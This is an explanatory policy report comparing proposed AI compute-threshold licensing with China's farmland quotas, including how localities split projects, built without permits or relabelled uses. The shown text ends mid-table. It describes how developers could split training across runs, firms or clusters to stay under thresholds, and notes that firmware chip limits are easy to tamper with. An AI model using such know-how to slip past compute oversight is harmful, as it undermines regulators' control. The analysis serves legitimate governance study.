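# Enforcing Compute Thresholds Through National Licensing: Split Projects, Local Workarounds and the Comparison With Land Quotas

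## What are compute thresholds, national licences and land quotas?

Training an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. "Compute" can mean either the calculations or the machines that perform them. A compute threshold is an amount of either above which a legal duty begins. Since 2023, authorities in Europe and the United States have written such thresholds into their rules, so far to make developers report on their models and manage the risks. Several groups of researchers and campaigners also want to require an authority's approval before a large training run can start, and to ban the largest runs.

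For decades, China has limited how much farmland each locality may convert to construction in a year and required Beijing's approval for the largest conversions. Local officials and developers have evaded both limits, often by splitting projects or by issuing permits they had no power to issue. This record is useful evidence of how a national limit on compute might fail.

### Measuring compute

The basic unit of compute is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal places. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOP it uses, while the speed of hardware is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A slow group of chips can therefore complete the same training run as a fast one if it runs for longer.

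Most regulators would probably prefer to measure a model's abilities directly. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) concede this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, but use compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Compute is a fair proxy on average. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (2024), performance rises with training compute, "with occasional surprising leaps". Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists some practical advantages: large runs need buildings that draw a lot of power, governments can restrict who obtains advanced chips, and operations can be counted, unlike the quality of an algorithm.

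A threshold such as 10^25 FLOP means little until one converts it into chips. The formula is a plain product:

training compute = number of chips × speed of each chip × share of that speed in actual use × seconds of running

Computing hardware is usually measured in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is hardware with the computing speed of one H100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia. Scher and colleagues put that speed at 989 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, or about 10^15 FLOP/s. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data and for each other. Assuming that 40% of the speed is used, one H100 performs about 4×10^14 useful operations each second and about 10^21 in 30 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP therefore takes about 30 days with 9,600 H100s or 290 days with 1,000, and both count as the same size in law. A small cluster of 16 H100s performs about 2×10^23 FLOP in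 a year.

These figures depend on the assumptions. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, assuming 50% utilisation and 8-bit numbers, which the chip processes twice as fast as 16-bit ones. Under the assumptions above, the same chips would need about five years. Any rule that limits hardware to limit training has an uncertainty of about this size, even if nobody cheats.

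### Reporting, licensing and forbidding

Legal thresholds differ most in the rules that apply above them. Above a reporting threshold, a developer may start without waiting for approval, but it must notify an authority, publish documents or run tests. Under national licensing, it may start only after a national authority has approved the activity. A compute cap forbids the activity above the threshold.

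Licences can take many forms. An article in Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, describes a possible system in which a developer gets a single licence before development begins and must keep meeting its conditions through training and deployment. The Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models* describes a broader regime for the United States, in which the government would track and license both the hardware for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day) and the creation of the models.

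Developers have more reason to evade a licensing threshold than a reporting threshold. A developer that stays just under a licensing threshold avoids months of waiting and the risk of refusal, whereas one that stays just under a reporting threshold avoids only some paperwork and public exposure. Good compliance with today's reporting thresholds would therefore be weak evidence that developers would comply with a licensing requirement.

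### The rules as they stand in October 2026

The EU AI Act sets the lowest compute threshold of the rules now enacted. As Ansari summarises it, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities", and its provider must assess and mitigate risks and report incidents. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that a run will meet it, but does not need approval for the run. The provider supplies the FLOP figure and makes the first judgement about which later events to report. Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* finds the scope of the incident-reporting duty legally uncertain, and notes that OpenAI has not said whether it reported a breach in Australia to the AI Office, the EU body that receives such reports.

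The threshold of 10^25 FLOP is also becoming outdated. *Summary* (2026), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US nonprofit, cites an estimate that about 30 models exceeded it as of 2025, the first of them OpenAI's GPT-4. Ansari writes that the training compute of frontier systems doubles about every six months, which means it grows tenfold roughly every 20 months. According to Ansari, *Training Compute Thresholds* (2025), a report by Erben, Negele and colleagues that the EU published, recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and reviewing it periodically. The Commission can change the threshold without a new act of Parliament, though the law contains no formula for doing so.

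Two American states use the higher figure of 10^26. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. They must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and those with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework. New York's RAISE Act has a similar design but is not yet in effect. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (Mondaq, April 2026) gives its start date as 1 January 2027, and *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (WXXI News, October 2026) reports that developers must register from November 2026. Registration is a filing by the developer, and neither state requires an official to approve a training run before it starts. In both states, developers calculate their own training compute.

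President Biden signed US Executive Order 14110 in October 2023 and President Trump revoked it in January 2025, but later proposals borrow from it. *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024) quotes the order's threshold for models, which was more than 10^26 operations in training, with a separate, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order also covered clusters, which are groups of chips joined so that they can work on one task. According to Ansari, providers had to report large clusters that exceeded 10^20 operations per second and also had networking faster than 100 gigabits per second. The order included the networking condition because chips constantly exchange intermediate results during training, so poorly connected chips are much less useful for it.

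At 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, the reporting threshold for clusters was about 100,000 H100s. A cluster just below that size, at 40% utilisation, would reach 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days. A company could therefore have completed a reportable run in a month on a cluster it didn't have to report, and the government would have relied on the company to disclose the run. The order did not require approval for runs or clusters.

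All these rules rely on self-reporting. Ansari reviewed the EU, the United States at federal level and the United Kingdom, and found no independent technical way in any of them to check whether a compute figure is accurate or whether a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

### Has any government begun to license AI nationally?

By early October 2026, neither the EU nor the United States had enacted a law requiring approval before a training run. The closest measure was Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order directs national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities and to design a framework in which developers may ask whether an unreleased model qualifies. Participation is officially voluntary, but Reddy writes that within weeks the government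 had used the system to shape the release terms of two of the most powerful models.

The Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank, goes further and calls the result "de facto licensing". Its main evidence is the administration's decision in June to apply export controls to Fable and Mythos, two models from the developer Anthropic, which forced both out of public access. The label seems fair as a description of the government's power, since a company that needs official goodwill to release a product is subject to something like a licensing authority. But this system would not serve as a compute licence. It depends on what a finished model can do in cyber operations, and it applies at release, after training has produced the weights (the numerical values that make up the model).

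Congress may yet create a federal regime by statute, and it could remove the state thresholds before replacing them. In comments on a proposed federal framework, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned Congress that if the clause displacing state AI laws takes effect before the federal system is working, there will be a period with neither in force. The institute also objects that the draft bases duties on terms such as "severe risk" without defining them, and that experts have no agreed methods for evaluating several of the dangers it names. Whatever its faults as a measure of danger, the 10^26 threshold avoids the problem of undefined terms because it is a specific number.

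### Proposals to license or forbid

Requirements for approval before training exist only as proposals. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) surveyed eight plans for international AI agreements and found four that name a compute threshold. Among those four, the highest threshold at which a ban would begin is a thousand times the lowest.

Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, propose the strictest limits. Their draft treaty bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP, and any further training above 10^23 FLOP of a model that predates the treaty. Before a run above 10^22 FLOP, the state concerned must give an international technical body the training code, the training data and an estimate of total FLOP. US and Chinese inspectors at the facility must then approve the run in writing, and either country's inspectors can refuse or demand changes. The estimate still comes from the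 side that wants to train, but here an outside body also sees the code and data behind it.

The same draft would require cluster registration, a duty to declare any connected group of AI chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents. That many chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, by MIRI's comparison, is roughly what a well-funded university laboratory owns. States would have 120 days to register these clusters and move them into monitored facilities, and would update the register every 90 days. The draft's rules would apply to far more than frontier models. By the team's count, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. The scheme is not national licensing in the strict sense, because approval would come from the inspectors of two powers and a third country's government could not grant it.

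*A Narrow Path*, a plan by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, leaves more room at the top and relies on national regulators. The campaign group behind it has put the licensing scheme into a short brief for governments, ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, which provides for three separate licences:

- A training licence, for a developer that wants to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The applicant submits plans for reducing risk, including procedures for shutting a system down.
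- A compute licence, for cloud providers and data centres that operate above 10^17 FLOP/s, or about 100 H100s. The holder must track its hardware and verify who its customers are.
- An application licence, for a developer that builds on a model already licensed. Approval is automatic unless the changes make the model significantly more capable.

Different parties will often hold these licences. A developer that rents its chips needs the first, while the data centre's owner needs the second, so a regulator could learn of the same run from two companies with different interests, an improvement on current rules. The application licence closes the gap that would let someone get approval for a modest model and then improve it. The regulator could also withdraw licences, delete systems and pursue criminal cases, and certain capabilities would be illegal even in models below every threshold.

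Anthony Aguirre's plan, in the *Appendixes* to Keep the Future Human, an essay published by the Future of Life Institute in 2025, caps training at 10^27 FLOP. Runs that the developer estimates at more than 10^25 FLOP are registered in a database at a US agency. This is registration rather than licensing, although Koopmanschap and Barten group it with licensing regimes. Whether a developer needs approval before training depends on the nature of the system. If the system is at once highly autonomous, general and intelligent, a national authority must first approve the developer's safety and security plan. Through a control built into the chips, hardware in a fast-networked cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s would also need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. The main essay explains that such a governor could release a set amount of training at a time and stop the work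 by withholding the next release.

Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, carry this idea furthest. Under their "offline licensing", a regulator or treaty body gives each chip a budget of FLOP. Once the chip has used up its budget, it stops or slows severely until its operator obtains a new licence. They think a version in firmware, the software built into the chip, could be ready within a year, but rate its resistance to tampering as low. Koopmanschap and Barten list the plan's cap as 10^25 FLOP, whereas the paper itself gives that number only as an example of what regulatory proposals cite. Since Koopmanschap is an author of both, the listing may well reflect what the group had in mind.

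| Proposal | Training forbidden above | Before a smaller run starts | Rule on hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP (10^23 for further training of existing models) | Above 10^22 FLOP: written approval by US and Chinese inspectors | Above 16 H100-equivalents: registration and a monitored site |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP: training licence from a national regulator | Above 10^17 FLOP/s (about 100 H100s): compute licence. Above 10^19 FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100s): forbidden |
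| Keep the Future Human | 10^27 FLOP | Above 10^25 FLOP: registration. Approval of a safety plan for highly autonomous, general and intelligent systems | From 10^18 FLOP/s (about 1,000 H100s): repeated remote permission. Above 10^20 FLOP/s (about 100,000 H100s): no running of models |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | A new licence whenever a chip's FLOP budget runs out | Limits on how many chips can work together, without a figure |

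The hardware limits in the table are easier to judge by how long a cluster just under them would take to reach the training limits. At 40% utilisation, a cluster just under the compute-licence threshold in *A Narrow Path* would need about eight years to reach 10^25 FLOP, where the training licence begins. A cluster just under the plan's absolute limit on speed would need the same eight years to reach the forbidden 10^27 FLOP. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the level at which training is banned, as calculated above. Few developers would wait that long for a model that would be obsolete on completion. But 16 H100s would pass the draft's lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP in under three weeks, and the team accepts that people could get that far on undeclared chips. In Aguirre's plan, a cluster just below the remote-permission threshold could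 reach the registration threshold in about 290 days.

The stricter proposals make the limit on hardware a backstop for the limit on training, which Executive Order 14110 failed to do. This works for a single cluster, but it doesn't stop an owner from splitting the work among 20 clusters, each slightly under the hardware limit.

### Land quotas, and why they bear on compute

Chinese land law has long had to deal with that problem. The central government decides how much farmland each province may convert to construction in a year, and provinces divide their share among cities and counties. These allotments are called land quotas. The Land Administration Law also sets size thresholds. Expropriating more than 35 hectares of ordinary cultivated land, or any of the specially protected "permanent basic farmland", needs approval from the State Council, the central government's cabinet. Provincial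 governments can approve the expropriation of smaller areas of ordinary cultivated land.

Thresholds of this kind encourage project splitting, which means dividing one project into parts that each fall below the threshold for higher approval. The best-known case is the Tieben steel works in Jiangsu province, which the State Council halted in 2004 after lower authorities had approved it in pieces. A local workaround is a permit, exemption or tolerance from a local authority that lets a project avoid central control. Splitting succeeds when nobody adds up the parts, and in many Chinese cases the official who didn't add them up also allowed a workaround.

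Compute structuring, the AI counterpart of project splitting, means dividing one training project among runs, companies or cloud providers so that no part reaches the threshold. Al Ramiah and colleagues list "task splitting" as a way round limits on individual chips. The standard remedy in both fields is an aggregation rule, which adds related parts together before comparing the total with the threshold. Local workarounds plausibly have an AI counterpart too, since a state or province that wants a data centre's investment and tax revenue has reason to review its paperwork leniently.

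No government has yet enforced a cap on training compute, so there is no record of how developers and local officials behave under one. Land quotas do have such a record, in court cases, inspections and satellite surveys. In both systems, the central government wants to limit a national total but can only act on individual projects, and it learns about those projects from people who would gain from bigger ones. This caused most of the trouble with land quotas in China. But a field stays where it is and anyone can look at it, whereas FLOP accumulate over time, leave no visible trace on the land, and can come from chips in several countries at once.

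## How did Chinese localities get round central approval of land?

A Chinese city could legally build on farmland only if it had approval for each site and kept the total area it converted within a quota. Some methods of evasion got round only one of these controls. Splitting a steel works into small sites could avoid the need for State Council approval, but on paper the project still used just as much quota. Building without seeking any approval got round both controls.

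### The quota and the approval

In China, the state owns urban land and village collectives own rural land. Farmers hold rights to use their fields and can transfer those rights under some conditions, but they cannot turn a field into a building site. The 1998 amendment to the Land Administration Law requires anyone who needs land for construction to apply for state-owned land. A factory owner who wants to build on a field must go through the local government, which expropriates the field from the village, compensates the farmers and leases it to the factory owner.

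The same amendment introduced the quotas. *Making Land Fly* (Xiao 2015) describes the annual quotas as the means of carrying out a land-use plan for the next 10 to 15 years. The plan also sets a long-term quota, and a conversion must fit within both quotas.

Zhejiang, a coastal province south of Shanghai, had 940,852 hectares of construction land in 2005, and its plan allowed it to add 191,748 hectares by 2020. The provincial government first set land aside for major transport, water and energy projects. It then allotted land for smaller projects and rural housing according to what each municipality already had, and divided the rest by urban area, economic output and predicted need. Hangzhou, the provincial capital, received 19,737 hectares, or about 1,300 a year. Governments generally do not publish the annual quotas, so outsiders can rarely tell whether a city has exceeded one.

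Approval of individual sites moved upwards over time. Until 1982, communes (the predecessors of today's townships) could build on farmland without asking a higher authority. County agricultural bureaus then took over the decision, and from 1986 every level of government from the county up had some power to approve. Since the amended law took effect in 1999, only the provinces and the State Council have held that power, although provinces have authorised some cities to handle conversions for them. Who decides depends on the type and area of land:

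| Land to be expropriated | State Council must approve | Province may approve |
|---|---|---|
| Permanent basic farmland | Any area | None |
| Other cultivated land | More than 35 hectares | Up to 35 hectares |
| Other land | More than 70 hectares | Up to 70 hectares |

In most years the State Council approves about 40% of the land and the provinces approve the rest. Beijing also controls officials' careers through the Communist Party, whose central leadership appoints provincial leaders and whose provincial leadership appoints municipal ones. In 2005 the State Council made each provincial governor responsible for protecting farmland. In theory, an official who let a city exceed its quota risked his job.

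### Why localities wanted more land than they were given

*Land Finance and Land Development Quota in China*, a draft paper that models dealings between Beijing and the localities as a game, traces much of the pressure to a 1994 tax reform. The reform made localities hand over most of the tax they collected from businesses and incomes but left their spending duties unchanged. The Budget Law also forbade them to run deficits. Fees from leasing land were among the few kinds of income they could keep.

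Developers pay these fees at the start, covering the whole rent for 40, 50 or 70 years, while farmers receive compensation based on the land's value for farming. The draft puts the fee at hundreds or thousands of times the compensation in one passage and at tens of thousands in another, so the multiple is unreliable, but the fee was clearly much larger. By the draft's figures, land-lease revenue rose from 0.48% of China's GDP in 2004 to 7.25% in 2013. In 2018 it reached 6.5 trillion yuan, equal to 36% of general budget revenue. Local governments also used land as collateral for bonds, so a city with more land could borrow more.

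Factory sites made money for cities in a different way, usually after an initial loss. A survey found that in southern Jiangsu, where the Tieben steel works was, expropriating and preparing one mu (a fifteenth of a hectare) cost about 200,000 yuan in the early 2000s. Cities leased the land to manufacturers for about 150,000 yuan a mu, and some charged as little as 50,000 to undercut their neighbours. At the typical prices, a city supplying a site of Tieben's size would have lost about 330 million yuan.

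The city hoped to recover the money through its share of the factory's taxes and through taxes on the shops and restaurants where the workers spent their wages. It released residential and commercial land sparingly and charged far more for it. A city that ran out of quota could lose both the factory and the sales of housing land that paid for it.

Officials also had personal reasons. The Party moves them to a new post every 5 to 10 years, and their prospects depend heavily on economic growth where they serve. Researchers have found that officials lease more industrial land early in a term and more residential land late in it, when they need revenue quickly. Provincial governments approve the sites below the size threshold, and their officials compete for promotion on similar terms, so the reviewer often wanted the same thing as the applicant.

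The quotas also added to the pressure. Xiao reports that they barely met demand, because planners had to forecast 10 to 15 years of growth in a fast-changing economy, and that the fastest-growing places did not necessarily receive more. The draft paper also points to planners' limited information, and adds that Beijing gains financially from keeping land scarce. Local officials therefore had some reason to regard their quotas as arbitrary, whether or not they supported protecting farmland.

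### The Tieben steel works

Jiangsu Tieben Iron and Steel, founded by Dai Guofang, was a private company in Changzhou, in the south-east of Jiangsu province. According to China Daily's *Illegal land use sinks iron project*, the company started planning a new works in 2002 and began building it in June 2003, on land in Changzhou and Yangzhong. The works was to produce 8.4 million tonnes a year and cost 10.6 billion yuan (then about $1.27 billion). Investigators found that it occupied 436 hectares illegally. Gong and Wang (2009), reporters for the business magazine Caijing, give slightly different figures of 8 million tonnes and 1,196 acres (about 484 hectares).

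Naughton writes in *Hunkering Down*, an analysis of that spring's economic crackdown, that the Changzhou city government split the works into several lower-value projects so that it could approve the investment and requisition the land itself. It also falsified financial accounts and pressured banks to lend. Gong and Wang likewise report that local officials subdivided the land and that loans were tied to the small plots. The split thus defeated controls on land, investment and credit, because all three depended on the size stated in a project's papers. China Daily adds that the builders started without approval from the local environmental authority and that someone used forged documents to obtain large loans.

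A local official close to the case told Gong and Wang that nobody had ever accused Dai or Tieben of bribery, and that investigators mainly blamed the local government for the land and lending violations. Naughton argues that the city was betting on a local firm that might break into a market long regarded as reserved for state-owned companies. If he is right, stricter rules against corruption would have done little to prevent the violations, because the officials were pursuing growth, which their superiors rewarded.

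Premier Wen Jiabao ordered an investigation in April 2004. Naughton describes a joint team from the state planning commission, the land ministry and the Ministry of Supervision, which reported to the State Council on 28 April. Gong and Wang put the number of ministries involved at nine. The State Council halted construction and told the provincial government to punish the officials, departments and banks involved.

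The authorities sacked several local officials and arrested eight of the company's managers, including Dai and his wife. China Daily's *Eight arrested over billion-dollar steel project* (2004) reports the charge as evading about seven million yuan in tax, which is less than a thousandth of the planned investment. By the time the trial opened in March 2006, prosecutors had reduced the charges to forging receipts to evade tax, which carried a maximum sentence of 10 years. Defence lawyers said that one of Tieben's suppliers had forged the receipts. When Gong and Wang wrote in February 2009, the court had not announced a verdict, Dai was under house arrest on bail, and six furnaces were rusting near the Yangtze.

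The company's founder spent years in detention on charges unrelated to land, and the officials who had divided the land lost their posts. These punishments were harsh, but they were not clearly a penalty for splitting. Naughton doubts that the abuses surprised anyone in Beijing. Steel investment had roughly doubled in 2003, the government wanted to cool the economy, and similar practices were going on around the country. He thinks the central government picked a serious case and publicised it to show resolve. The case is therefore good evidence of how splitting worked, but it does little to show that Beijing could reliably detect it.

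The shutdown also did not stop China's total steelmaking capacity from growing. Gong and Wang write that it frightened private entrepreneurs and that the economy began to slow. But by 2008, capacity had reached nearly 500 million tonnes, almost double the 2004 level. Much of the growth came from state-owned mills.

Beijing responded on 29 April 2004 by suspending approvals for converting farmland throughout the country. The implementing rules, *关于在深入开展土地市场治理整顿期间严格建设用地审批管理的实施意见*, issued by the Ministry of Land and Resources and the planning commission (NDRC), barred authorised cities and provincial land departments from processing conversions. Urgent projects in fields such as energy, transport, water, health and education could still go ahead, but only with the State Council's approval. Officials had to certify that a project was urgent before the application for land could begin.

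The ban amounted to a temporary threshold of zero. It removed the advantage of splitting projects, but it also meant that every urgent hospital and power line needed approval from the central cabinet. The ban lasted six months, according to CECC's *Southern Weekend Publishes Review of China's Land Crisis in 2004* (2005), a summary by a US government commission that monitors China. In October the State Council (2004) issued a decision tightening land management for the longer term.

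### How many parts does a split need?

Naughton does not say how many projects Changzhou created, and neither do Gong and Wang. The smallest number that would have worked follows from the threshold. If all 436 hectares were ordinary cultivated land, the calculation is:

436 ÷ 35 = 12.46, so at least 13 parts

Thirteen equal parts would cover about 33.5 hectares each, just within the province's limit. With twelve, each part would cover 36.3 hectares and so need State Council approval. If the site contained no cultivated land, the 70-hectare limit would apply and seven parts would be enough.

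Lowering the threshold does not help much. If the limit were halved to 17.5 hectares, the same site would need 25 parts instead of 13, adding only 12 sets of papers for a project worth over 10 billion yuan. The paperwork grows roughly in proportion to the number of parts, so it would stay trivial for such a project even at much lower limits. An aggregation rule would defeat the split, because the 13 applications would count as one for 436 hectares, far above the current 35-hectare limit.

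The threshold for permanent basic farmland is zero, so a locality can't avoid central approval by dividing the site. It would have to misdescribe the land or take it without approval. A zero threshold therefore changes the form of evasion, but it also means the central authority must handle every small case.

Splitting the project kept it out of Beijing's review, but it still needed provincial approval. No expropriation was small enough for a city to approve alone, so thirteen applications for neighbouring plots should have gone to the Jiangsu provincial government. If Changzhou requisitioned the land on its own, as Naughton describes, it exceeded its powers even on the smallest plot. The plan could work only if the province approved the applications without adding up the plots, or if nobody sought its approval.

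The quota should have been an obstacle too. A site of 436 hectares is about a third of the land that Hangzhou, a provincial capital, could add in an average year under its later plan. Dividing the site doesn't change its total area, so an accurate land register would have shown a sudden and very large use of quota in one place.

### Routes that needed no split

Localities often started with a whole district instead of a single factory, marking out "development zones" with roads, power and cheap plots to attract manufacturers. Qin (2004), in *Illegal land development zones cut*, reports that the land ministry counted 6,741 zones with a planned area of 37,500 square kilometres, more than the area of all China's existing cities and townships. Over 4,730 of the zones, about 70%, broke land laws or regulations. Cancelling the illegal ones would remove 24,100 square kilometres from the plans, more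 than 5,000 times the area of the Tieben site. Much of that land was probably still fields, since these were planned areas. But the unlawful zones involved far more land than any single split project, and local governments had created them openly.

Renting village land is less visible because the approval rules apply when the state expropriates land, and a company that leases a field directly from the village creates no expropriation file to review. Chinese auditors call this "renting instead of acquisition". *Audit results of land management and land funds of 24 cities* reports that 51 enterprises in four north-eastern cities and counties used 187 hectares of rented land for factories, housing and other buildings. The average was under four hectares per enterprise, far below any threshold for central approval, so these firms were probably trying to avoid the cost and delay of expropriation,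 and the use of quota, more than State Council review.

Renting appears to have been a small part of the problem in the places the same audit covered. After the auditors reported, local authorities corrected 11,727 hectares of irregular expropriation, over 60 times the area of the rented land. Nine cities and counties had also broken the rules on tenders and auctions when transferring 614 hectares to users. In those cases the state had taken the land first, and officials broke the rules in how they chose the new user.

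Some developers built first. The auditors found land in use before approval, and Tieben had been under construction for almost a year when the State Council stopped it. Officials can easily refuse an application, but demolishing a finished building destroys a large investment and perhaps hundreds of local jobs. A developer with a friendly city government could therefore reasonably expect a fine and a late permit. Officials in Beijing later tried to catch violations sooner with satellite images and a land inspectorate, since a violation is much easier to reverse when only the foundation has been laid.

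Changing the description of a project is harder to document. An applicant can evade a ban on a land use by describing the building as something else, and luxury housing and golf courses are natural candidates for this. *Govt Cracks Down on Illegal Villas* (Ma, 2019) reports that the central government banned the use of land for new villas in 2008 and that developers found ways to keep building them. In Jilin province, the authorities demolished two golf courses and 187 unauthorised luxury houses at a resort that the conglomerate Wanda had built for 20 billion yuan, and 32 officials faced punishment. Ma does not explain what the applications for these projects had claimed, so these cases show that forbidden uses continued for years, but not how much relabelling contributed.

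At least one legal category was so loose that officials could use it without falsifying anything. China's constitution permits expropriation in the "public interest", and the draft paper on land finance notes that the relevant statutes leave the term unclear. A local government could therefore expropriate village land for a private factory or a shopping centre and argue that growth benefits the public.

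In the Qinling mountains of Shaanxi province, private owners illegally built hundreds of villas on agricultural land, the largest on nearly a hectare of basic farmland. Beijing repeatedly ordered the villas demolished, but the province did little until a senior official from the Party's disciplinary body arrived to lead an inspection team. Investigators eventually looked into nearly a thousand officials. The villas stood in plain view for years, so the obstacle was a lack of local cooperation, and better detection would have helped little.

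Coastal cities could also make new land by filling in the sea, which used no farmland. *Reclamation projects to face tough hurdles* (Li, 2018) reports that this had eased land shortages and provided space for industrial parks, but that illegal and irregular projects had damaged marine ecosystems. In July 2018 the State Council ended local authorities' power to approve reclamation and limited new projects to key national strategies.

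Li's report does not make clear whether localities had been dividing reclamation projects to stay below a central limit. The remedy would have dealt with splitting anyway, because a local authority that cannot approve reclamation of any size gains nothing by dividing a project. But it would not stop a developer who ignores the permit system. Construction of the Sun Moon Island resort in Hainan, for example, had begun without the proper permits, and Li's article shows it at a standstill.

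Finally, senior officials sometimes approved what they had no right to approve. The South China Morning Post's *Party elite in Henan censured for land grab* describes a large redevelopment that began in 2003 in Zhengzhou, the capital of Henan province. The Party's disciplinary commission gave serious warnings to a former vice-governor of Henan and a former mayor of Zhengzhou for approving it illegally. By then the former mayor had become Zhengzhou's party chief, a more senior position. A warning was a light penalty compared with Dai's years in detention, and an ambitious official might well have accepted the risk.

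### Lawful flexibility: Chongqing's quota certificates

Some localities built more than their original quota without cheating. In December 2008, Chongqing, a vast municipality in western China, auctioned "land quota certificates", each of which gave its holder the right to convert a certain area of farmland. The mayor, the party secretary and a deputy minister of land and resources attended. According to Xiao, the government demolished scattered farmhouses, moved the residents into apartment blocks that took up less ground, and counted the reduction in built-up land as new quota.

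Suppose a village occupies 10 hectares and its new apartments occupy 4. The other 6 hectares go back to farming, and a developer near the city can buy the right to convert 6 hectares there. The certificate for this right does not include a particular plot, so the developer still has to acquire one. The total built-up area stays the same on paper, whereas unauthorised building increases it. The ministry had also approved the scheme in advance, and it allowed only Chongqing and Chengdu to run full quota markets.

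Some critics of the certificates called the demolitions a disguised taking of peasants' land. Xiao found that the effect on the people who moved was mixed and depended on where they lived. The central government also went back and forth on the scheme.

The promised farmland lies in a remote village and the new buildings stand beside a city, so an official who wants more construction also has a reason to certify farmland that is poor or does not exist. Trading seems a far better way to relieve a tight cap than tacitly permitting illegal building, but only if somebody independent checks what the seller has given up.

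### How much land did localities take illegally?

No single figure covers all these practices, but one indication is that the authorities investigated 70,000 cases of illegal rural land transactions in 2004, according to CECC's *Chinese Report*. That was the year of the national crackdown, so the number reflects unusual effort by investigators as well as the behaviour of localities. It also counts all cases equally, whether they involved a shed on a field or an industrial estate.

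According to official figures in China Daily's report on Tieben, industrial development took 427,800 hectares in 2003, of which 229,133 had been farmland, 17% more than the year before. The same report gives the total loss of farmland that year as 2.67 million hectares. Recorded construction therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the loss, and even perfect enforcement against illegal building would not have prevented most of it.

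These totals depended on localities to report what they had done. In March 2004, shortly before the Tieben case became public, the land ministry stopped approving new construction land for more than 20 cities because they had failed to submit reports on their land use since 1999. China Daily's *Ministry stops land use approvals for cities* (2004) lists Beijing among them. The national figures for those years deserve some caution, since even the capital had not submitted its reports.

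Successfully split projects are probably the largest gap in the record. A 33-hectare plot with a valid provincial permit counts as lawful conversion unless an investigator connects it to the plots next door. Rented village land may stay registered as farmland after a factory has opened on it. Counts of illegal cases therefore capture the cruder methods best, and a fall in the number could mean either that localities had begun to obey or that they had become better at making evasion look lawful.

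## Did inspectors and satellites stop illegal land use?

Inspectors and satellite images probably reduced illegal building on Chinese farmland, but they did not stop it. Recorded violations fell sharply after 2007, when a national land inspectorate began work and satellite checks spread to more cities. Some of that fall probably reflects weaker enforcement during the global financial crisis. Over roughly the same years, China's built-up area grew much faster than the national plan allowed, partly because governments approved more conversion than the quotas permitted.

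### How the controls were meant to work

The six-month suspension of farmland conversion in 2004, which followed the Tieben case, was the simplest control. An inspector who found a new factory on a field had little need to check its papers, because few projects could have a valid new permit. But the suspension stopped only lawful approvals, so it did not affect developers who were already building without permits.

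In 2006 the land ministry added a penalty for exceeding the annual quota. It would deduct the excess from the locality's quota for the next year. A city with an annual quota of 1,000 hectares that used 1,200 would get 800 the next year. The penalty works only if the ministry knows how much land the city actually used and refuses to top up the smaller quota.

Satellite images gave the ministry information it had lacked. The ministry compares images from different dates, picks out land that has changed use, and sends the results to the local land bureau. Local officials still do most of the checking, comparing each site with the conversion permits, and the ministry re-examines a sample of their answers. According to *The Impacts on Illegal Farmland Conversion of Adopting Remote Sensing Technology* (Zhong, Huang and colleagues, 2014), this shifted the burden of proof to local governments, which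 now had to show that a suspicious conversion was legal.

The first inspection used images of 66 large cities from October 1998 and October 1999. The ministry repeated the inspection in most years but skipped 2003 and 2004, when illegal building was rising quickly. The inspection covered 172 cities in 2009 and the whole mainland from 2010. Since 2020 the ministry has distributed images every quarter, which gives a developer less time to finish a building unseen.

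The State Council set up the land inspectorate in 2006, and it began work in 2007 with a head office and nine regional bureaus. It had only 360 posts and could not punish officials itself, but it could refer them to the Ministry of Supervision, demand that a local government correct violations, and freeze approvals for converting farmland. A freeze would hurt a city that relied on selling land far more than a fine would.

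Offenders already faced fines, demolition and, since 1997, criminal charges for illegal conversion. The government issued rules for sanctioning officials in 2000. In 2008 it revised them to set a numerical limit on illegal conversion and make officials answerable for failing to prevent it. According to Zhong and colleagues, satellite inspection deterred violations because it uncovered them more quickly and easily than older methods, and because Beijing had strong control over the promotion of local officials.

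According to *Can improving law enforcement effectively curb illegal land use in China?* (Chen, Chen and Shen, 2021), local governments acting on the inspectorate's advice in its first year closed 63 illegal development parks, referred 256 people for possible prosecution and returned about 167 hectares of illegally occupied land. The authorities recorded some 99,000 hectares of illegal land use that year, so for nearly all offenders the practical risk was a penalty other than losing the land.

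### What the official record shows

The table combines official yearbook figures reported by Zhong and colleagues and by Sun (2021) in *Politicised Enforcement in China*. The satellite column gives the share of the mainland's area in inspected regions.

| Year | Satellite coverage | Farmland illegally converted (ha) | All land used illegally (ha) | Cases | Average case (ha) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
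| 1999 | 0% | 5,482 | 28,675 | 166,042 | 0.17 |
| 2003 | 0% | 17,771 | 68,374 | 178,654 | 0.38 |
| 2004 | 0% | 19,263 | 80,759 | 114,526 | 0.71 |
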